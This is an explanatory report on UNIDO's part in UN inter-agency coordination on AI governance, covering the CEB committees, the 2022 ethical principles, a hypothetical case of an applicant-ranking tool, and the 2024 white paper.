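# UNIDO's part in United Nations coordination on AI governance

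## The UN bodies that coordinate AI policy, and UNIDO's place among them

The United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), based in Vienna, is the UN specialized agency for industrial development. It is one of several dozen UN bodies that have tried to work out a common position on artificial intelligence (AI). Their main forum from 2020 to 2025 was the Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which deals with telecommunications, and UNESCO, which deals with education, science and culture, ran the group. UNIDO was an ordinary member and supplied material, chiefly on industry and small firms. According to ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2022* (2023), UNESCO and the UN Secretariat's technology office led the drafting of the group's 2022 ethical principles. Those principles and the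 2024 white paper on AI governance were published in the name of the whole UN system, so it is hard to tell what any one agency contributed to them.

### What UNIDO can and cannot do

UNIDO helps developing countries build and modernize their industry. It ties its AI work to the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals that UN member states set for 2030, and singles out Goal 9, on infrastructure, innovation and sustainable industrialization. Much of the work is technical cooperation, meaning projects inside a country that supply equipment, training and advice.

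In Namibia, where thorny Acacia bush has been overrunning farmland, a UNIDO team built a machine-learning model that identifies the bush in high-resolution satellite images. A local plant can then harvest it and turn it into animal feed and charcoal. The project began in 2017, according to ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2021* (2021). At a workshop on AI in manufacturing in July 2023, UNIDO (2023) presented lessons from Namibia alongside others from Belarus, Jordan, Tanzania and Venezuela.

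None of this gives UNIDO power to regulate AI. It cannot license a model, ban a use, fine a company or oblige a government to pass a law. When UNIDO calls one of its AI publications "normative", as it did with a 2021 guide for small firms, the word refers to advice that firms and ministries are free to ignore. UNIDO's internal organization also suggests a non-regulatory role, since a speaker biography from ITU places AI in the portfolio of its directorate for technical cooperation, alongside job creation and competitiveness.

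UNIDO can bring what it has learned from factories, small businesses and industry ministries to policy discussions. It describes its role as bringing "industrial development perspectives and the voices of developing countries" to global digital processes. Industrial development is within its mandate, but the claim to bring the voices of developing countries needs qualifying, because no government has authorized UNIDO to speak for it in a meeting of UN agencies.

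### CEB and its two committees

The UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination (CEB) is the highest coordinating body, where the heads of UN organizations meet under the Secretary-General. UNIDO's Director General is a member, along with the heads of ITU, UNESCO, the World Bank and others. Two committees do most of the board's preparatory work. The High-level Committee on Programmes (HLCP) handles policy, and the High-level Committee on Management (HLCM) handles internal administration.

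HLCP matters more here because it created the working group. Its members are senior staff responsible for policy and programmes, and their executive heads authorize them to make decisions for their organizations. UN CEB's *Updated terms of reference of the High-level Committee on Programmes* (2021) provide for two regular sessions a year, each at least four weeks before CEB meets. Usually, HLCP approves a text and CEB then endorses it.

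The committees made their division of work on AI explicit at a joint meeting in October 2023. They asked the working group for a paper on global AI governance and set up a task force under HLCM to deal with AI inside the UN's own offices. Under UN CEB's *Terms of Reference* (2024), the task force was to develop a framework on how UN organizations use AI. The division is not strict, because the 2022 principles, which came from the HLCP side, also concern the UN's own use of AI.

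Governments have no seat on CEB or its committees, which is the basic reason these bodies' decisions do not bind states. A state takes on a legal obligation by, for example, ratifying a treaty. Even UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which member states requested in 2019, negotiated and adopted in November 2021, is not binding. HLCP's role was to comment on a draft.

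CEB texts do not bind every CEB member. HLCP has to work within the founding instruments of its member organizations, and a member can stay out. In 2019 the International Monetary Fund declined to endorse CEB's plan on AI capacity, citing its mandate and legal status. A footnote on the first page of UN CEB's *A United Nations system-wide strategic approach and road map* (2019) records the refusal. For an agency such as UNIDO, an endorsed text is therefore best understood as a commitment among executive heads, each of whom must then carry it into the rules and projects of their own organization.

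### How the working group came about

CEB began to look at AI in November 2017, together with cyberspace and biotechnology, according to its overview, *Artificial intelligence*. Its first substantial product was the 2019 road map that the Fund declined to endorse. CEB described the road map as an internal plan for helping developing countries build AI capacity, with special attention to people in extreme poverty. ITU coordinated the drafting and commissioned a contribution from the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society.

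The road map divides capacity into four layers: infrastructure; data; human skills; and policy, law and human rights. It then sorts proposed actions by how clear AI's effects are. Where the effects are fairly clear, UN agencies should act at once, for instance by extending broadband. Where they are less clear, agencies should gather evidence, and where they are mostly speculative, agencies should allow experiments within guardrails. The road map covers industry only briefly. Under one guiding principle, capacity-building should promote "productive transformation of the economy", and a footnote adds that firms cannot use AI without technical facilities, payment systems, insurance and legal services. These subjects fall within UNIDO's remit, though nothing connects the wording to UNIDO.

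UNESCO was meanwhile leading separate work on ethics. HLCP had a drafting group to prepare the UN system's comments on UNESCO's draft recommendation. UN CEB's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes on its virtual consultation* (2020) lists the group's twelve participants, which include the International Labour Organization and the Food and Agriculture Organization but not UNIDO.

This drafting group proposed a standing inter-agency group on AI ethics, with UNESCO as a possible coordinator. When HLCP discussed the idea on 29 July 2020, members liked it but disagreed about its scope. Some wanted the group to cover only ethics. Others wanted to add data protection and environmental questions, to include biotechnology and neurotechnology, or to cover digital policy in general. Several entities were suggested as possible co-leaders.

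HLCP settled the matter at its next regular session, which met on 1 and 14 October 2020. It created a time-limited working group on AI as a whole and put UNESCO and ITU jointly in charge, which brought the ethics work and the capacity work under one roof. The group first met in March 2021, and HLCP approved its terms of reference the same month. UN CEB's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)* gives its four tasks:

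- to help UN bodies exchange information with one another;
- to strengthen the UN system's internal capacity;
- to complement and contribute to existing efforts;
- to help agencies cooperate on capacity-building for member states.

All four are about how agencies work together, and none involves making rules for governments or companies. The last fits UNIDO's technical cooperation most closely.

Later in 2021 the group drew up a workplan and divided the work among sub-teams, each with a lead. UN CEB's *Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* lists topics including ethics, capacity development, procurement, education, justice, foresight and industry. CEB does not name the leads. UNIDO may well have led the work on industry, but that is a guess based on its mandate.

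Sources differ on the size of the UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI. A note in its *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* gives "over 40" UN entities. UN CEB, writing after the group's HLCP mandate ended in October 2025, gives "nearly 50", and ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*, which describes the group as entering its sixth year, gives "over 50". Gradual growth would explain the differences. All three figures count entities, which can include departments of the UN Secretariat as well as organizations.

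### When UNIDO joined

On 5 July 2023 UNIDO wrote, "This year, UNIDO participates in the inter-agency working group on AI". Read alone, the sentence misleadingly suggests that UNIDO joined in 2023, more than two years after the group began.

UNIDO was already taking part in 2021. On 9 December of that year, it announced a guide to AI for small and medium-sized enterprises, which it presented as "further to its participation" in the working group (UNIDO, 2021). ITU's survey of UN projects from the same month supports this. UNIDO's entry gives 2021 as the project's starting year, traces its origin to the working group and lists the group among the partners. Neither UNIDO nor ITU gives a date of admission, but UNIDO was in the group by December 2021, and probably somewhat earlier, since the guide took time to write.

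The phrase "this year" may only mean that participation was among UNIDO's activities for 2023. The office in charge had also changed. The contact for the 2021 guide worked in a directorate for digitalization, technology and agri-business, while the 2023 contact headed a division for digital transformation and AI strategies. A new division might well describe inherited work as its own. Under either explanation, the sentence does not outweigh two records from 2021.

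UNIDO's contact with other UN bodies on AI goes back even further, through a different channel. According to ITU (2018), UNIDO was among the 32 partner agencies that met on 16 May 2018 to discuss their roles in AI. ITU's *UN activities on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) also lists UNIDO among the 38 UN partners of AI for Good, ITU's summit and programme of events. That partnership is separate from the working group, and being a partner is not evidence of belonging to the group.

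The guide for small firms is the clearest example of UNIDO's work in the group's first year. It began with a gap analysis for HLCP, which found that UN agencies were doing little together to help small firms with AI. A further analysis found that practical guidance for such firms in developing countries was especially scarce. UNIDO prepared the guide with ITU and the International Trade Centre to fill this gap, and companies including Siemens contributed.

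The guide takes a firm through five stages. The firm first assesses its processes and readiness, then sets up a legal framework and commits resources, puts its data in order, starts to base decisions on data, and finally tests an application in a pilot. This is advice on adopting AI and has little to do with governing AI in the sense of the later white paper.

In ITU's 2021 survey, UNIDO reported under "lessons learned" that getting support from other partners had been "a significant challenge". The March 2023 edition repeats the remark unchanged. It links to the finished guide but still lists the project, which was also meant to produce a practical toolkit, as in development. Agencies write their own entries for these surveys, so an admission of difficulty deserves more trust than the usual claims of impact. The admission also suggests that membership in the working group gave UNIDO a reason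 to start the project and partners to list, but not much help.

### What a member agency can do

Answering a survey is the least demanding way to take part. HLCP gives each line of work to a lead entity, whose duties include mapping what organizations are already doing. ITU did this for AI through its annual collection. For the 2021 edition, it contacted 46 entities, and 40 took part, reporting 228 projects. UNIDO's chapter grew from five pages in that edition to twelve in the next. Survey answers are the easiest contribution to trace because they appear under the agency's name, but a long chapter shows that an agency is active and is only weak evidence of its influence.

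An agency can change a joint text more directly by commenting on drafts. Under the HLCP rules, lead entities must consult all relevant organizations before they finalize a document, but the published reports rarely show who asked for what. At the July 2020 meeting, for example, members wanted the text on ethics to deal more firmly with the duties of corporations, and UN CEB attributes such points only to "members" or "a member". An agency that wants credit for a sentence in a joint paper has to keep its own record of the comments it sent.

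The HLCP secretariat prefers to receive drafts four weeks before a session and circulates the papers two weeks before. An agency that first reads a paper when it is circulated has missed the stage when the lead entity was still open to substantive changes.

Joining a sub-team, such as the one on industry, takes more staff time but lets an agency help write the first draft, which later readers mostly adjust. HLCP also expects entities that lead a sub-team to find resources for the work and see it through to implementation, which may be a good reason for a small agency not to lead one.

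Finally, each organization has a representative on HLCP who can propose agenda items and speak before the committee approves a text. The lead entities get five minutes to present a paper, and UN CEB asks other speakers to take a system-wide view and avoid "extensive accounts of their organization's activities". A UNIDO representative would therefore get further by arguing that a paper on AI overlooks manufacturing in poorer countries than by describing the project in Namibia. HLCP also expects its members to promote the finished texts within their own organizations.

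## Applying the 2022 ethical principles inside a UN agency

The Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in the United Nations System affect staff more directly than the other texts that HLCP members take back to their organizations. They apply whenever a UN organization builds, buys or runs an AI system. They set out ten short headings, which each organization has to turn into a procedure.

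### Drafting and approval

UNESCO and the Secretariat's technology office oversaw the drafting of the principles, which adapt the substance of UNESCO's 2021 recommendation for UN organizations. HLCP approved them in July 2022 and CEB endorsed them that September, according to CEB's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

There is no evidence that UNIDO helped draft the principles, though it may have. UN CEB credits the draft to representatives of "several United Nations system entities" and names only the two that led the work. UNIDO sent two people to HLCP's online meeting of 28 July 2022, but the minutes attribute no remarks to UNIDO. The two may not have come for the AI item, since the meeting first discussed measures of progress beyond gross domestic product, a subject close to UNIDO's work on industrial statistics.

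### What the Principles cover

In condensed form, the ten principles are:

1. Do no harm: agencies should not use AI in ways that cause or worsen harm, and should respect human rights throughout.
2. Defined purpose, necessity and proportionality: each use should serve a legitimate aim within the agency's mandate and go no further than that aim requires.
3. Safety and security: agencies should identify and reduce risks to people and the environment over a system's whole life.
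4. Fairness and non-discrimination: agencies should aim for a just distribution of benefits, risks and costs, and prevent bias.
5. Sustainability: agencies should keep assessing environmental, economic and social effects, including those on future generations.
6. Right to privacy, data protection and data governance: agencies must respect people's privacy and their rights over their data.
7. Human autonomy and oversight: people must be able to decide whether to use a system and to override it.
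8. Transparency and explainability: agencies should tell people when AI informs a decision that affects their rights or benefits, and give understandable reasons.
9. Responsibility and accountability: people or legal entities must answer for AI-based decisions, and agencies should investigate harm.
10. Inclusion and participation: agencies should consult the people affected when they define a system's purpose and look for risks.

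The 2022 Principles are commitments by UN organizations. Like other CEB texts, they do not bind states, and they place no duties on software companies or factories. They affect a supplier only when a UN agency writes matching terms into a contract. The Principles cover a model that a UNIDO team builds, such as the one for finding bush in Namibia. They would not apply to a Namibian feed plant that bought its own AI system to sort its output, even if UNIDO had recommended the purchase. UNIDO's 2026 principles for industrial AI are a separate text.

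### Turning the headings into steps

An agency has to begin by defining the AI system's purpose. It should write down which decision the system will inform, who will use it and what would count as success. "Improving efficiency" is too vague, because almost any result could pass for an improvement.

The next test is necessity, which means comparing the system with the simplest alternative that might do the job. A system that passes can still fail the further test of proportionality. For example, face recognition may be the fastest way to register people at a workshop, but saving a few minutes does not justify collecting biometric data.

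The risk assessment should establish who could suffer harm, how badly, and whether the agency could reverse it. Consulting the people concerned at this stage is useful because they often know things that the project team does not. At its July 2022 meeting, HLCP also heard a proposal to certify AI systems before deployment. The Principles do not require this, so the agency still decides whether to go ahead.

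Someone needs the authority and enough time to reject what an AI system produces. Agencies generally may not let AI make decisions that affect a person's fundamental rights.

The agency should document the system's purpose, data and tests, and every time staff overrode it. This is harder when the agency did not build the system. In 2022 the working group's leaders told HLCP that outside developers had made most of the AI systems in UN use, so an agency should secure access to technical records before it signs a contract. A later catalogue of UN projects classes 325 of 363 AI applications as mostly customized. That figure can still be consistent with the leaders' statement, because contractors also build custom systems and staff who use a standard office assistant seldom report it as a project.

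Monitoring has to continue after launch, because a system that worked for last year's applicants may fail with this year's. The Principles offer the least guidance on redress. They call on agencies to investigate harm and take appropriate action but create no appeals body, so each agency has to provide its own.

### What HLCM's framework adds

HLCM's task force on AI had to make the Principles usable. Its co-chairs came from the International Fund for Agricultural Development, the UN refugee agency and the Secretariat's technology office. CEB (2024) instructed it to describe "methods to evaluate, direct, and monitor the use of AI" and to keep the result in line with the Principles. Razali and Eales, two representatives of a federation of UN staff associations, recorded in *HLCM Task Force on the use of AI in the UN System* the understanding that the policy should be "operational", meaning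 that organizations could use it to guide their internal use of AI. HLCM adopted a Framework for a Model Policy in October 2024, which CEB (2025) described as a major outcome of the session.

The task force's instructions to evaluate, direct and monitor fit the steps above. An agency evaluates a system by examining its purpose, necessity and risk. It directs the system by assigning oversight and requiring records, and it monitors what happens after launch, including complaints.

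An agency also has to grade its uses of AI by risk, because not every use needs to go through every step. UNIDO could require little more than a rule about confidential data when a staff member has AI summarize a public report and checks the summary. It could require testing and a clear label for a chatbot that answers firms' questions about UNIDO programmes. Any system that influences who receives assistance should go through every step, and UNIDO should not allow a system to make that decision alone.

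The task force's second product, CEB's *Report on the Operational Use of AI in the UN System* (2024), includes a questionnaire called PRISM for choosing among possible AI projects. It also includes risk categories from the World Intellectual Property Organization for judging commercial AI products.

### A hypothetical case: ranking small manufacturers

Suppose that 600 small manufacturers in one country apply for technical assistance from a UNIDO project that has room for 60. Staff consider using an AI tool, trained on records of earlier projects, to rank the applicants so that officers can start with the most promising. The example and its figures are invented.

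The tool's purpose is hard to define. One of the performance indicators in UNIDO's *Programme and budgets 2026–2027* (2025) is the number of firms with improved management practices. A model trained to predict that outcome could rank highest the firms that were already well run and would have improved without help. To direct help where it makes the most difference, UNIDO needs records of similar firms that received none. Without those records, it should give up the ranking and use the tool for a task whose results it can check, such as spotting incomplete applications.

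The tool must also be necessary. Reading all 600 applications at 20 minutes each takes 200 hours, so the tool can save at most five weeks of one officer's time. The obvious alternative is a published checklist with points for each criterion. UNIDO could apply both methods to past applications and see which better identified the firms that went on to benefit. If the checklist did about as well, the tool would be unnecessary. Even if the tool did slightly better, five weeks of work is a modest saving compared with the harm of wrongly turning down firms that needed the help.

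Checking the tool for fairness means comparing how often it selects firms from different groups. Suppose men lead 400 of the firms and women lead 200, and the tool's top 60 contains 50 firms led by men and 10 led by women. The selection rates are 12.5 per cent and 5 per cent. That gap does not prove discrimination, but UNIDO would have to explain it, particularly since it has a target for women to lead 70 per cent of newly established startups. One possible cause is an input such as past bank loans, which depend on the owner's access to credit as well as the quality of the firm. Deleting the owner's sex from the data would not solve this, because the loan history would still reflect unequal access to credit. UNIDO should run the same comparison for rural firms and for those that apply in a local language.

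Human oversight can fail without anyone noticing. An officer with 600 files and a finished ranking will be tempted to accept the ranking. The UN's data protection rules for the Secretariat define automated decision-making as a decision made by automated means without human review or intervention (UN, 2024). An officer's signature would keep UNIDO's tool outside that definition on paper, even if the officer had read nothing. A log of how often officers changed the order, and why, would be better evidence of human review. UNIDO could also have officers assess a random sample of files without seeing the scores. The sample would need to include firms from the bottom of the list, because officers who read only the top won't find a good applicant that the tool ranked 500th.

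Rejected firms should be told that AI informed the ranking and which facts counted against them. If an officer cannot explain a firm's rank from its file, the tool does not meet the transparency principle. Privacy matters even for business applicants, because the tax and loan records of a one-person workshop are largely its owner's personal data. Safety and sustainability matter much less, because a small model that processes application forms uses little energy and poses no physical danger.

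Finally, an appeal cannot help a firm once all 60 places have gone. UNIDO could hold back five places until the appeal deadline has passed, and give the appeals to an officer who took no part in the first decision. If nobody appealed, UNIDO should check whether the firms knew that they could. Its auditors could also examine the tool, because UNIDO's *Internal Audit Policy* (2021) lets them audit all of the organization's processes, including those in countries that receive technical assistance.

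### UNIDO's own rules and use of AI

UNIDO does not appear to have published an internal policy on AI, though it may have one that only staff can see. In UNIDO's document numbers, "AI" stands for "administrative instruction". AI/2022/03, for example, contains its *Investigation Guidelines* (2022). The UN Secretariat has been more open. In March 2025 it sent staff updated guidance on generative AI and promised them more tools for summarizing meetings, drafting and preliminary analysis (UN, 2025). UNIDO is a separate organization, so it needs its own rules.

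Little is known about how UNIDO uses AI internally. Its March 2025 budget proposal includes investment in "AI-driven solutions" and process automation to make the organization more efficient, but does not name the systems. The proposal sets aside about €8.3 million for information and communication technologies under organizational effectiveness, with no separate figure for AI. Its indicators for information technology include the availability of critical systems and staff satisfaction. Neither would reveal an unfair ranking tool, although UNIDO notes that its list of indicators is not exhaustive.

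Smith (2026), in *UN agencies embrace AI as budgets fall and staff demand rises*, reported that budget cuts and demand from staff were pushing UN agencies to expand their use of AI. UNIDO also has reasons to automate, but the pressure on it looks somewhat different, because it was asking for a 5.8 per cent larger regular budget. Its spending on technical cooperation had grown by more than 25 per cent in both 2023 and 2024, and it expected to deliver €808 million of such work in 2026–2027 while keeping established posts at 574.

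The task force's report on operational use does not list UNIDO as a contributor. Its three lists cover the UN entities that sent written comments (more than 30), joined working meetings or took part in consultation calls. The report cites UNIDO's support for Jordan's AI sector, but that is help to a member state, not internal use. UNIDO may still have contributed to the model policy, which a different subgroup prepared.

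### Who checks compliance

Like any CEB text, the Principles depend on each organization's willingness to apply them, which is their main weakness. HLCP members recognized this problem in July 2022, when they called for robust accountability and mechanisms to monitor implementation, discussed when enforcement would be appropriate, and raised the need for funding. The presenters agreed that guidance should follow and that funding was an important question. The committee approved the draft the same day without settling the question of enforcement.

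HLCM's framework for a model policy addresses the complaint that the Principles are too general to use. It saves small agencies from writing their rules from scratch, and if many agencies follow it, outsiders will find their policies easier to compare. It does much less about enforcement, because it changes nothing inside an agency until the agency issues its own policy. UNIDO could do this through an administrative instruction, which it already issues to staff on other subjects. An instruction on AI would also give its auditors a specific standard for judging systems such as the ranking tool.

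## How the 2024 white paper was made and what UNIDO put into it

The working group wrote about governing AI outside UN offices, while HLCM's task force drew up rules for AI inside them. The resulting paper, the UN Chief Executives Board's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024), mainly lists treaties, standards, guides and institutional experience that UN bodies already have and that might help with AI. UNIDO answered the survey for the paper, appears in three paragraphs of the main text, and has more entries than any other agency in the annex of instruments. It is much harder to show that UNIDO changed the paper's recommendations.

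### From request to endorsement

The joint session that requested the paper took place in Copenhagen on 4 October 2023, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the HLCP-HLCM Joint Session* (2023). The working group started at once, reading recent proposals for international AI institutions and studying the existing bodies those proposals use as models, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. At the same time, it sent a survey to 57 UN entities, and 45 replied, including UNIDO.

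The group then interviewed ten entities by video for 45 to 60 minutes each, and sent some questions in advance. It chose them for the depth and relevance of their replies. Relevance could mean having instruments on AI or a related subject, experience with complex global problems, or work on the main risks the survey had identified. The group did not name the ten. UNIDO had instruments on AI, but so did UNESCO, ITU, the World Health Organization (WHO) and several others, so there is no good reason to assume it was interviewed.

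CEB saw an early analysis of the survey on 9 November 2023, five weeks after the request. In December the group shared preliminary findings with the co-chairs of the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert panel that was preparing its own proposals. A survey done this quickly favours agencies with a list of publications ready to send, which may partly explain why UNIDO's list is so long.

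HLCP discussed the full draft in New York in March 2024. According to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-seventh session* (2024), members strongly supported it and pointed to further risks to peace, financial stability, decent work, international shipping and gender equality. Some of these risks match one agency's mandate closely enough to suggest which agency raised them. None is specific to manufacturing. UNIDO had a delegate at the session, but the report attributes no remark on AI to UNIDO.

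The committee approved the draft subject to final inputs from its members. Final approval came on 16 April 2024, after a system-wide consultation, according to the UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI's note on the advance version.

The date of CEB's endorsement is less clear. The executive heads endorsed the white paper "electronically outside the CEB session" held in Santiago on 2 and 3 May 2024, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Summary of deliberations* (2024), which gives no date for the endorsement. The white paper still carries that session's document number. It also contains a note that CEB "welcomed" the outcome, but this note was already in the April version, so it cannot refer to the May session. It probably refers to November 2023, when the board welcomed the two committees' work on AI.

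### What the survey found

Of the 45 entities that replied, 37 were using AI or exploring possible uses, and about 28 of those 37 had internal guidelines on AI. The UN Chief Executives Board describes the 37 as "over 80 per cent of United Nations entities", but that is their share of the entities that replied. If none of the 12 entities that did not reply was using or exploring AI, the share of all 57 would be 65 per cent. The published results give only totals, so they do not show whether UNIDO had guidelines.

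Most respondents put data bias, discrimination and a deepening digital divide among the top three risks for the UN system to address. AI-generated misinformation, hasty deployment without safeguards, and cybersecurity came next. Asked what the UN should do first, nearly all chose building the capacity of public administrations, ahead of AI literacy and digital public infrastructure. Most respondents usually serve governments, which fits this choice. The published highlights do not mention factories or industrial policy.

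### What the paper covers and recommends

One of the white paper's three focus areas is existing instruments, a term the working group used for anything from a binding treaty to a toolkit. Some deal with AI directly, as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation does, and some deal with related subjects such as data protection. Others are older laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. For example, a convention against discrimination in employment covers hiring whether or not a firm uses software to do it. The group stated that it was not assessing the quality of these instruments, so the list can't be used to judge how good they are.

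Another focus area is the functions that AI governance needs, such as scientific assessment, standard-setting, monitoring and help for poorer countries. The most instructive example is the International Civil Aviation Organization. It adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote, and states must follow them or give notice that they differ. It cannot punish anyone, but many countries write its standards into national law, and the United States can bar a flight that does not meet them. The group thought that AI regulators could learn from this, but it had a large reservation. An authority can inspect an aeroplane before it flies, whereas AI systems come from many scattered developers, some of whom release their models openly, and countries still disagree about how safe AI systems need to be.

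The remaining focus area is how UN bodies include outsiders and keep their rules up to date. ITU, for example, can approve a technical standard in as little as five weeks. WHO takes technical advice on AI from companies, has experts filter it, and leaves the decisions to governments so that companies don't write their own rules. Any agency that works as closely with industry as UNIDO does needs a similar safeguard.

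Four of the paper's proposals matter most for industry.

The working group argued that agreement comes more easily on narrow problems. Governments could agree to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals partly because the tasks were specific, such as replacing chlorofluorocarbons in refrigeration equipment. The group therefore expected certification of AI systems to differ by sector. This gives an industrial agency like UNIDO a reason to take part in AI governance, since a robot arm beside a worker raises different issues from software that scores loan applications.

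In a combined toolbox, UN agencies would present their instruments on AI together, so that a government would not need to know which agency published each one. HLCP members widely supported the idea in March 2024. The group also suggested building on the "more impactful initiatives" but offered no criteria for choosing them.

The group called for **"dual action"**, meaning that governance should address AI's safety risks and its uses for development together. Its model was the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which restrict weapons while protecting peaceful uses of the same science. It also gave a political reason, that recognizing a technology's benefits draws more countries into negotiations. The group acknowledged elsewhere in the paper that the comparison with weapons treaties has a weakness. AI systems are more diffuse than fissile material, so checking them in advance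 is very different. The group gave little guidance on what to do when the two aims conflict, for instance when a safety test delays a tool that a poor country wants now.

The group wanted UN bodies to provide sandboxes, controlled settings where governments, companies and others could develop and test methods of assessing AI risk, including methods for a single sector. For example, regulators from five countries could apply the same checklist to a system that inspects welds and see whether they reached the same conclusion.

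All of these are recommendations to the UN system. The paper's summary opens with world leaders' concerns about existential risks from AI, but on these risks the group called only for "further deliberations" on whether the UN system can play a role. It gave no reason, though a likely reason is that an inventory of existing instruments has little to offer where few or none exist.

### Where UNIDO appears

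Paragraph 28 cites UNIDO's report *Gender, Digital Transformation and Artificial Intelligence*, which reviews policies and initiatives to promote gender equality through AI strategies. The white paper describes the report's contents but gives no evidence that it was used. It does give some evidence of use for the paragraph's other examples. Scotland drew on guidance from the UN Children's Fund (UNICEF) for its AI strategy, and the international police organization INTERPOL and 15 law enforcement agencies tested a UN toolkit.

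Paragraph 41 lists UNIDO among seven bodies whose instruments serve the particular needs of their sectors. The examples that follow cover health data, medical devices, education, urban planning and policing, but not manufacturing, the obvious example for UNIDO.

Paragraph 91(c) is the most useful of the three mentions for UNIDO. It presents AIM Global, UNIDO's alliance on AI for industry and manufacturing, as an example of how the UN system works with companies, alongside examples from ITU, UNESCO and the UN human rights office. The paragraph describes who takes part in the alliance and what it is for, but includes no results.

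Paragraph 26 does not include UNIDO in its list of bodies with instruments "focused directly on AI governance", although the annex marks three of UNIDO's entries as being on AI. Both can be correct, because a guide that helps a firm adopt AI is not necessarily about governing it.

### Counting the entries in annex IV

Annex IV is a 72-row table of instruments that shows which entity supports each one, whether it is binding and how closely it relates to AI. UNIDO is listed in 11 rows (15 per cent), including one shared with unnamed partners and one shared with the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD) and the UN regional commission for Asia and the Pacific. The table below compares UNIDO with some of the other entities.

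| Entity | Rows | Marked as on AI | Marked as binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIDO | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| UN human rights office | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| UNICEF | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| International Labour Organization | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| UNESCO | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| WHO | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| ITU | 1 | 1 | 0 |

UNIDO leads only in the first column. UNESCO has more entries directly on AI, and the human rights office has seven binding treaties, while UNIDO has none.

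Even the first column depends on how agencies filled in the form. ITU put more than 100 published AI standards, and 120 more in development, into a single row. If it had given 100 published standards a row each, the table would have 171 rows and UNIDO's share would drop to about 6 per cent. The counts also depend on which agency is credited. A report by the High Commissioner for Human Rights is listed under the Department of Economic and Social Affairs. If it were listed under the human rights office, and only what UNIDO produced alone were counted, UNIDO and the human rights office would have nine each.

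The rows also list very different kinds of things. UNIDO's three entries on AI are AIM Global (an alliance), the gender report, and *Empowering SMEs through 4IR Technologies: Artificial Intelligence*, apparently the 2021 guide for small firms. Six others cover digital topics more broadly, including digital technology in lean manufacturing, the least developed countries, national policies for small enterprises, and a tool that national standards bodies can use to assess their digital maturity.

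The last two, marked as applicable to AI, are the Abu Dhabi Declaration, which UNIDO's General Conference adopted, and a staff-written practical guide to an international standard on innovation management. The declaration may carry the most political weight of the eleven. The working group wrote that instruments negotiated and approved by member states have a particularly high standing.

So the count is decent evidence that UNIDO had produced a good deal of relevant material and made the effort to report it, but it isn't a basis for ranking agencies by importance.

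### Did UNIDO shape the text?

Several passages read as if UNIDO could have written them, because they concern industrial development, small firms and the position of poorer countries in supply chains, which are all part of UNIDO's work. In paragraph 2, the working group asked that rules take account of the limited resources of small and medium-sized firms, and it later suggested that disclosure requirements vary with a company's size. It described an AI value chain running from hardware through cloud platforms, data and models to applications and services, and warned that some countries supply only the minerals and metals for chips while most of the profit goes elsewhere. It added that trade curbs on those minerals could disrupt AI development and widen the gap between countries.

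Others in the UN system also deal with these subjects. The International Trade Centre, which helped UNIDO with its guide for small firms, also answered the survey, as did UNCTAD, whose work on the AI divide the paper cites. At the March 2024 meeting, Philip Thigo, a member of the Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body, brought up small firms in the global South. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the advisory body's final report, published in September 2024, also mentions both critical minerals and support for small enterprises.

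The passages on small firms and minerals would probably be in the white paper even if UNIDO had sent nothing, because several others were raising the same points. The eleven rows in the annex almost certainly came from UNIDO, since the working group compiled that list from what entities reported, and the mention of AIM Global probably did too. UNIDO can therefore confidently be credited only with a set of examples. Its survey reply or its comments on the drafts might show that it contributed more.

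### A network of agencies or an office at the centre

In the white paper, the working group also argued that existing agencies should share the work of governing AI through a "network of networks". AI affects nearly every sector, and each agency already has knowledge and contacts in its own. New international law is slow to make, while existing instruments are available now. The group's best example was cybersecurity, where ITU helps countries set up emergency response teams, the UN drugs and crime office handles cybercrime, and other UN bodies deal with human rights and with conflict between states. At the Santiago session, several CEB members likewise wanted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement that governments were then negotiating, to draw on "existing expertise and institutions".

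The UN AI Advisory Body, which had received the white paper's preliminary findings, took a less favourable view of UN coordination. "Coordination is also lacking within the United Nations system", it wrote, because many agencies touch on AI governance within their own mandates but none covers it comprehensively. It saw similar gaps outside the UN, where it counted 118 countries that took part in none of seven prominent AI initiatives and found that standards bodies had no agreed definitions of words such as "fairness" and "safety". It proposed a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, to coordinate the various efforts.

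The two sides are closer than this suggests. The advisory body also called its approach networked, decided against recommending a new international agency for the time being, and wanted the office to use existing UN resources first. The working group conceded that the UN system had to strengthen its coordination. They disagree on whether agencies can coordinate as equals or need a central office to coordinate them.

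The white paper cannot settle whether the agencies work together or duplicate each other's work, because a long list of instruments is consistent with both and the agencies were describing their own usefulness. UNESCO and the UN Development Programme (UNDP), for example, each offer governments an assessment of their readiness for AI. UNESCO was piloting its version in a first group of 50 countries, and UNDP had used its own in three and planned to extend it to 35. The working group pointed out that UNDP had built its assessment on UNESCO's recommendation, but a ministry that received both questionnaires might still not see why both were needed.

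The advisory body's reasoning has a gap, because limited mandates do not prove poor coordination. Any division of labour gives each participant a limited mandate. A small office would also have trouble directing specialized agencies such as ITU and UNIDO, which answer to their own member states.

When the working group's leaders reported to HLCP in October 2024, they said the group's work had been "crucial in shaping the discussions" of the advisory body, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-eighth session* (2024). That may be true, but it did not really answer the criticism, because the advisory body still concluded that coordination was lacking.

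UNIDO has a stake in this dispute. Its mandate for industry secures it a place in a network organized by sector. The UN AI Advisory Body named nine agencies that could contribute on sectoral applications and governance, and six organizations that could lend staff to the proposed office. UNIDO was on neither list, though both were open-ended.

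## How UNIDO has pursued industrial concerns alongside and after the white paper

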